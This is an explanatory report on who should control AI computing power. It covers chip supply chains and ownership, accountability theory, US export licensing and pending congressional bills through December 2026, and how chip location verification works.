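# Who should control AI computing power: national governments, companies or international bodies

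## What control over AI computing power consists of

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems. It comes mainly from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. The most capable systems need so much compute that whoever controls the chips can influence who builds such systems and on what terms. Governments already restrict chip exports, subsidise domestic chip factories and attach legal duties to very large training runs. Using chips and data centres to monitor, steer or restrict AI development is called compute governance. Some people would entrust it to national governments, some to companies and some to an international body. Much of their disagreement is about whom the controller would have to answer to, and what would happen if it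 could not justify its decisions.

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training combines the weights with pieces of data by multiplication and addition, compares the result with the desired one, adjusts the weights, and repeats. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, whereas an AI chip does thousands in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in training measures how much compute a model took. The finished model needs chips again whenever somebody uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), part of the research institute's ongoing estimates of AI hardware, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between R&D and serving users.

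### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) gave the argument for governing AI through its hardware its standard form by comparing compute with the other things a developer needs. (Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter.) The paper started from the evidence that compute matters a great deal. The amount used for notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and performance had risen fairly regularly with it. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, because the computing power that a given sum buys took two years or more to double, and the rest came from higher spending.

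They then rated each input and the resulting trained model on four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

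Compute is detectable because it takes up space and uses electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large for its time, drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. By the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's computers together drew 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Purchases of power on that scale are hard to hide, though an owner could put a site underground or inside another industrial plant. It is much easier to hide what the machines are doing. A satellite image can show a building with cooling equipment but not whether it holds AI chips, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers instead.

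Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever physically possesses them can keep other people from using them, by cutting the network cable or the power. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published, because copies cost almost nothing and the original owner cannot take them back. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also rival, meaning that while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

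The argument needs most care where it relies on computing power being quantifiable. An inspector can easily establish a data centre's capacity by counting its chips and reading their speed from the specification, but it is harder to establish how much of that capacity went into a particular model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules and voluntary schemes of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking the figures or of finding a training run that a developer had left out.

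The fourth property, concentration of supply, makes the other three more useful because a government that wants to track or withhold chips has to deal with only a few firms. It is also why compute controls could give a few actors a great deal of power, a danger that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

Even complete control over chips would constrain the biggest developers and deployments far more than smaller ones. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so once the weights are public, control over large data centres does little to stop small users. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. Some narrow models, for instance in military or biological work, may be dangerous without needing a large cluster.

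### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The chain begins with design. Nvidia and AMD in the United States design chips for sale, Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium series), and Huawei does the same in China. Designing a leading chip takes a year or more, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, and produces files that describe the chip's physical layout. Those files go to a factory, nearly always one owned by TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes a single Taiwanese company as the maker of almost all AI chips. To print the finest patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Each processor also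 needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, chiefly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor into one unit.

A government with authority over any one of these firms can hold up everyone further down the chain. China has tried to build its own chain, with limited results so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and that this share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

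A few companies own most of the finished chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Together they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The estimate counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Peak speed is a rough guide to how chips perform on real work. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own AI chips, called TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026).

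That Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle figure would raise the Chinese share to over 8%. Counted by location instead of ownership, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two counts differ partly because American companies also build data centres abroad, where another country's police can reach their chips.

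All these numbers quickly go out of date. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in these chips, roughly a tenth of the world stock nine months earlier.

Companies that own AI chips don't do all the computing themselves. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to about 1.2 million, but both rent nearly all of it from cloud companies, which supply computing power over the internet. Some suppliers compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now has its own AI laboratory, rents part of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

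### The separate powers inside "control"

Five American companies control the world's compute in one sense, according to the ownership figures, but possessing chips gives them only some of the powers that make up control. One power is making the rules, which determine which buyers, uses or countries may have chips and how large a training run must be before it attracts legal obligations. The others are seeing who is using what; allocating chips by price, by preference or by command; switching off machines or disconnecting their users; and punishing people or companies through fines, prosecution or exclusion from future supply.

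Writers divide control over computing power in different ways. Sastry and colleagues list three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Ansari lists monitoring what chips do, verifying claims about them, and enforcing limits. Neither list treats making the rules as a separate item. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for any authority, ideally a legitimate one, that can change how things are done, including company executives and coalitions of governments. This broad definition is useful for describing tools that anyone might use, but it leaves open who should use them. "Enforcement" also covers both stopping a machine and penalising its owner, although different bodies usually do these.

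These powers can be divided between governments and companies, as they were in the United States from 2023 to 2025. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies with very large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power to the federal government, and required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The President made the rule, but the government depended on the cloud companies to report who was renting their machines. Those companies still chose their customers and set their prices, and because they had the chips in their buildings, they could disconnect a customer within minutes. The government would have been responsible for punishing a company that failed to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report but left the companies with all the powers that came with possessing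 the chips.

### What it means to answer for power

The requirements of accountability are fairly clear inside a democracy, where voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it. But chips cross borders, and no elected government has authority over all the states and companies that handle them. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) addresses this situation. It defines accountability as the right of some parties to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must accept the standard, and the authority of those who apply it, as legitimate. A state that relaxes its chip controls because it fears retaliation has therefore not been held to account, since pressure alone does not meet this definition.

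*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish and leaves that to parliament. But consequences must be possible, so openness alone is not enough. A chip manufacturer that published a yearly report on its tracking software would inform the public, but it would be accountable only if a particular body could question it about the contents and it could face consequences for bad answers. Consultation before a decision is useful but also falls short, because it involves no judgement afterwards.

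Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell whom to blame for a decision that has passed through several offices. The division of powers over compute makes this problem acute. If a university loses access to chips, the cloud company can blame the government's rule, and the government can blame the company's reading of it. An actor may also face several forums with different demands. A cloud company answers to its shareholders, its home regulators and the regulators in each country where it has data centres, and one of them may condemn conduct that satisfies another.

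For Grant and Keohane, accountability always works after the fact. They distinguish it from checks and balances, which require several parties with different interests to agree before anyone can act. A presidential veto is therefore a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Bovens draws the line less sharply and lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences of being held to account. The distinction has practical importance for compute, though it matters little for most public business, where fear of later sanctions restrains people in advance. Once a forbidden training run has finished, the model exists and its owner can copy it. If an official wrongly shuts down the chips that run a hospital's software, the harm comes long before any hearing. An arrangement that relied only on later review would be accountable by Grant and Keohane's definition but would still give poor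 protection.

The definitions don't specify who is entitled to judge. Grant and Keohane find two answers in the history of political thought. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The World Bank's officials and its critics both call for accountability but mean different things by it. Officials can truthfully say they are accountable because they report to superiors and ultimately to the member states, while critics can truthfully say the Bank does not answer to the poor people who live with the results of its projects.

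The same dispute arises in compute governance. An American official who refuses an export licence answers to the President and to Congress, but a company in Nairobi or Jakarta that goes without chips as a result had no part in choosing either. Nvidia's directors answer to shareholders, most of whom will never notice how the firm treats a small customer. Moving the decision to an international organisation does not settle the dispute. Grant and Keohane argue that such organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, but they mean mostly that the organisations answer to the governments that created them. Advanced AI may affect nearly everyone, and nobody has a way to give nearly everyone a vote on who gets chips. An arrangement can usually offer people outside it only a right to information, to a hearing or to compensation, or the practical option of getting compute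 elsewhere.

### Five questions for any controller

These distinctions can be turned into five questions to put to anyone who holds power over compute.

1. Who appoints the people who decide, and who can remove them? The answer identifies those who delegated the power, and dismissal is the plainest sanction they have.
2. Who sees what the deciders do? A forum that learns of a decision only from the people who took it can hardly judge it.
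3. Who can appeal? A buyer, a developer or a state may need someone independent to review a refusal or a shutdown, with authority to reverse it.
4. What stops misuse while it is under way? This asks for a check in the sense of Grant and Keohane, such as a second body whose consent the decider needs, or a court that can act within hours.
5. What can outsiders do? Here the participation model comes in, on behalf of people whom the decisions affect and who appointed nobody.

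An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. Voters may be able to remove an elected government easily, but people in other countries cannot. A company may have a strict board but no appeal procedure.

The candidates for control differ in which powers they already hold. States write the laws, license exports and can imprison people. Manufacturers, Nvidia above all, decide what goes into a chip, including any means of locating it or turning it off. Cloud companies know their customers and can disconnect them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Industry groups can agree on common standards, but these bind members only as far as they wish. Alliances of states can combine their control over different steps of the supply chain and set terms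 for countries outside the alliance. International bodies have almost none of these powers today. Proposals would let them inspect data centres, run a jointly owned one, or hold some of the signatures that chips would need to work.

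## The United States: export licences, the President and Congress

The United States has more power over AI chips than any other state, and it uses much of that power by deciding who abroad may have them. A company that wants to sell a controlled AI chip to another country needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. American law lets the department allow or block exports of advanced chips without any input from Congress, according to a late 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

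### How a licence decision works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide, for reasons of national security and foreign policy, which products need a licence, for which destinations and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes those decisions into the Export Administration Regulations, and exporters work through the regulations in order.

The exporter first calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The exporter then divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its performance density. This second measure prevents manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same capability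 as several smaller chips. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2.

Whether a chip needs a licence then depends on its destination and the customer. Until November 2026 exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia, and over a resale inside Malaysia, because the chips are products of American technology.

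Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments then review the application. Depending on the kind of sale, they start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption, which the regulations call case-by-case review. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President. Officials may attach conditions to a licence, such as a limit on quantity. People who deliberately ship without a licence can be imprisoned for up to twenty years. BIS can also put a foreign firm on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send that firm American technology.

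Courts play little part in export licensing. The 2018 Act exempts it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to ask federal judges to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A refused applicant can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, so the agency reviews its own decisions. Judges mainly hear constitutional claims and the cases of people the government prosecutes or penalises. Congress can change the law, hold hearings and demand documents, but it doesn't vote on individual licences.

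### How policy has changed since 2022

The present controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said in a notice that they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS replaced a limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on performance density, and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a total processing performance of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under both lower thresholds.

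In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration published a much wider scheme, the AI Diffusion framework. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries could obtain practically none. Most of the world, including India, Switzerland and Poland, was in the middle tier and faced national quotas, though data-centre companies could get approval to exceed them. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the rules that later replaced the framework.

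The framework's designers were trying to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and to stop Chinese companies from using American chips elsewhere. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the framework, the industry analyst Dylan Patel pointed to Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. He attributed much of that growth to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

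The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, which covered most of the world. The framework stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the administration formally rescinded it in November 2026. Congress did not vote on the framework or its withdrawal.

Policy on sales to China itself changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20. By August it was ready to license them again, and President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from licensed sales in China. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, subject to a 25% fee. The other conditions included third-party review and limits linked to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

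*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China, so the figure shows what officials were willing to permit rather than what China received. The public learned of the approvals six months later, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

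The payments may also conflict with the Constitution, which forbids duties on exports, and with the 2018 Act, which forbids fees for processing a licence application. Both points are open to argument, but a company that wants the licence has little reason to raise them in court.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Export controls cover goods that cross a border or change hands. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet receives no goods, and for years this was lawful. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule against the practice, which took effect three days later.

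One part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS believes buyers are unusually likely to pass chips on to China. Holland & Knight's guide describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. The Commerce Secretary may designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). American companies need no licence for their own data centres in the first five countries if they file monthly reports, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

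The other part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the peak power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A large cluster in 2024 already had 20,000 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between them. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

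The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies needs American authorisation even if it bought its chips long ago, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Operators that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence. BIS invited public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force.

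The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for remote access wherever it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it because existing controls on physical exports do not cover remote access. Under the November rule, BIS regulates the rental market indirectly, through the chips that go into a data centre and how the operator uses them. The Act would close a gap in the law, but it would also give the executive still more discretion, because Commerce could choose whether to require licences.

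### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

Congress's main attempt to reduce that discretion began with the H200 decision. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their own version in April 2026. The two bills share most of their wording but differ in how Congress could respond to a licence it opposed.

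The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would apply to sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other embargoed country that the Secretary of State added. It would ban the strongest chips outright, using a TPP threshold of 21,000, which the H200 falls below and Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed. The ban would also cover chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 if their TPP was at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's, so China could not buy a new design that only matched the H200.

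For weaker chips, down to about the level of the H20, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The period would be 60 days for papers arriving between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. BIS would have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the buyer would not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers or damage the American lead in installed computing power. The committees would receive the analysis behind each certification.

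Mast's version adds a way for Congress to block the sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered for the annual defence bill in June, would bar officials from issuing a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, compare this with the procedure that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The power is weak because a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and a President whose officials want to grant the licence will rarely sign. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. Banks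 and Warren's bill, as introduced, contains no blocking procedure.

The bill's firmer limits leave officials no choice. Both versions would cancel all existing licences for these chips, including whatever remained of the 880,000 approvals. BIS would then have to refuse every new application until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning what the bill calls "the artificial intelligence race". It could not change the technical thresholds for a further two years, and after that it could do so only by consulting the committees and winning a majority vote among the departments that oversee exports. Presidents have made every change since 2022 by issuing a new rule, but under the bill a later President could not allow Blackwell sales to China by that means alone.

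Some of the President's own supporters attacked the bill. The activist Laura Loomer warned that it would transfer control from Trump to Congress, and that a Democratic House could then approve sales to China. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post complaining that the bill would limit Trump's authority. Loomer is right that the President would lose discretion, but neither text lets Congress approve a sale, only delay or forbid one. Congress also would not review licence refusals or restrictions on countries such as Malaysia, so the new oversight could only make the controls stricter.

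By November 2026 the White House had begun to help write the bill, though without endorsing it. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, Mast disclosed that the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. The provisions would write into statute a policy that so far rests on the November rule, which a future administration could withdraw as easily as this one withdrew Biden's framework.

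### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

Legislators attach other measures to the annual National Defense Authorization Act because it nearly always becomes law. In 2025 Banks and Warren tried this with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China or other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October, but the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators published on 7 December left it out, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) records. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with the White House's support. At a Senate hearing a year later, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. The Overwatch Act keeps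 part of the idea in its certificate about supply for American customers.

The 2026 measures started from a similar position. The House passed a defence bill without comparable chip provisions, but in July Banks got the Overwatch Act into the Senate's version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Of two companion measures, the Chip Security Act covers tracking chips and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment.

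Huang then admitted to an affair with a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Her former company, Megaspeed of Singapore, was under investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Meanwhile, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. The Republican Speaker of the House and his likely Democratic successor both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

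On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that all three measures had cleared the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last legislator whose consent the negotiators needed, had agreed the day before to include them. Her sources expected the full text within days. The compromise bill still needed publication, a vote in each chamber and the President's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one had a good chance of becoming law, but important details remained uncertain. Eastland described the ban on Blackwell-class chips as lasting at least 18 months, whereas three days earlier Lau and colleagues had called the ban in the revised bill permanent. The three measures did not include the Remote Access Security Act.

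### Whether national control answers to enough people

Supporters of national control can point to institutions that no company or international body has. In 2024 voters elected a President who dropped the Diffusion framework, and in November 2026 they gave control of Congress to a party whose leaders had promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip exports. The committees that will investigate can compel witnesses to testify and demand documents. The government can also investigate suspected smugglers, as it did with Megaspeed. Commerce opened the case in 2024, demanded records from Nvidia in 2025 and inspected sites with the Singapore police, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

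The same case shows how slowly these powers can work and how open they may be to influence. BIS placed Megaspeed on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents lost the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. Elections are an imprecise way to correct a single licensing decision, because voters judge the whole administration every few years, and the courts hardly offer a more precise one.

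None of these institutions is accountable to the foreigners whom the rules bind. A Malaysian cloud company now needs Washington's permission to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor next door needs only to file reports. The Malaysian company may send BIS a comment, but in this case only after the rule has taken effect, and in Bovens's terms consultation is not accountability. The controls can also harm countries that did not choose them. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the United States forced Japan and the Netherlands to join its controls on chipmaking equipment, and that China's retaliatory restrictions on rare earths threatened production at electric-car makers. The essay weakens its case by claiming that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with the country's armed forces, which the Pentagon's list contradicts.

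One reply is that every state decides what leaves its territory, and that wanting to buy its goods gives foreigners no right to vote on its laws. This is a persuasive defence of refusing to sell, but a weaker defence of the November rule, under which BIS regulates which customers a Malaysian company may serve with machines it already owns.

Another reply is that foreign customers can buy elsewhere, and that fear of losing them restrains Washington. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and marketed them that way. He sees the same thing beginning with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.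 Such competition may well restrain American policy over a decade, but it offers little to a buyer in Jakarta this year, because Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

The other main objection is that a power justified by security becomes something to sell. The 15% and 25% payments are the clearest evidence. The timing of the November rule also supports this objection, because the administration issued it on the day Trump left for a meeting with China's President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report carried by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, noted that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings. It also gave a less strategic explanation, that Commerce was under pressure to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Both motives may have played a part.

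The administration's defenders answer that licensing on strict terms protects security without leaving the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers. They could add that voters elect a President to bargain with other governments, and that Presidents have long used arms sales to do so. But these arguments do not explain the 25% fee. It does not reduce any danger from an H200 in Chinese hands, and if the chip poses no danger, there is no security reason to withhold it. Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware might be a sound reason to sell, but that reason would apply equally without the fee.

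The certificates in the Overwatch Act would help here, because officials would have to justify a sale to China on grounds of security and supply, not revenue. They would not help a Malaysian or Brazilian company that BIS turned down, which could still appeal only to the Under Secretary in charge of BIS.

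## Nvidia and chip tracking: the manufacturer as overseer

An export licence governs the sale of a chip, but the buyer can later move the chip or resell it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that his company's chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A government that wants to track the chips can turn to the manufacturer, which designed them and writes their software. Congress is close to making location checks a condition of export, and Nvidia now says it will require them of some foreign customers. Both changes make the manufacturer responsible for monitoring buyers, even though it earns money from each sale to them.

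### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is. In the usual method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server measures how long the exchange took, and because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be. The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply.

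Suppose the reply arrives after 1 millisecond. Light covers 300 km in that time, but the message had to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most half that distance away:

distance ≤ (300 km per millisecond × 1 millisecond) ÷ 2 = 150 km

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, which lowers the limit to roughly 100 km. The chip is probably nearer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. But a cautious inspector would assume 150 km, since a cheat could use a radio link, whose signals travel at almost the full speed of light.

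An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the landmark, but a slow one might be caused by a congested network, so it doesn't prove that the chip is in China. Inspectors can narrow the area by using several landmarks, though they often don't need much precision. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away.

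The method has several gaps. A chip that is switched off or still in its box cannot reply, and the owner of a silent chip can blame a fault. Someone who extracted the secret key could put it in another device near the landmark, which would answer while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. A reply also shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the owner could move it before the next check.

Even a perfect check wouldn't show who was using the chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents computing power abroad. To detect that, an inspector would need the data centre's customer records.

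### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures negotiators have agreed to put in this year's defence bill, would require checks on AI chips sent abroad. Its final wording was not public as of 4 December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three chip measures had undergone "minimal changes". The details below come from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered as an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives in June.

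The amendment covers data-centre AI chips that are already under export control, and computers containing them. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Its requirements apply only to chips outside the United States. Companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, would have to meet these requirements, but companies that only manufacture them, such as TSMC, would not.

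Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets someone reliably check whether it has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. The amendment lists three kinds and lets the Commerce Secretary accept others:

- **Audits:** inspectors visit the buyer's approved site from time to time and count the chips.
- **Attestations:** an American company or its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, periodically certifies that it can account for every chip. An American company must also show that it has kept continuous control of them.
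- **Signals:** a trusted landmark server times the chip's replies, using secure software or firmware (the basic software built into a device).

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to certify its own data centres abroad, while a small Malaysian one might have to install tracking software. An earlier version, from the House Rules Committee (2025), was stricter because it required every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location.

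| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Must issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Must report on possible stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after each assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

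If the President signs the bill this month, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until about the end of 2030. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first step instead of a year. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones or move incriminating equipment. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules, since the amendment doesn't prevent them.

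The amendment does not settle who would run the landmark servers or keep their results. It allows Commerce to check the location and ownership of exported chips itself, and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Commerce could demand information for that record from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The amendment also extends the 2018 export control law's confidentiality rules and exemption from ordinary court review to the new system. A foreign owner would have no right to see or correct its entry in the record.

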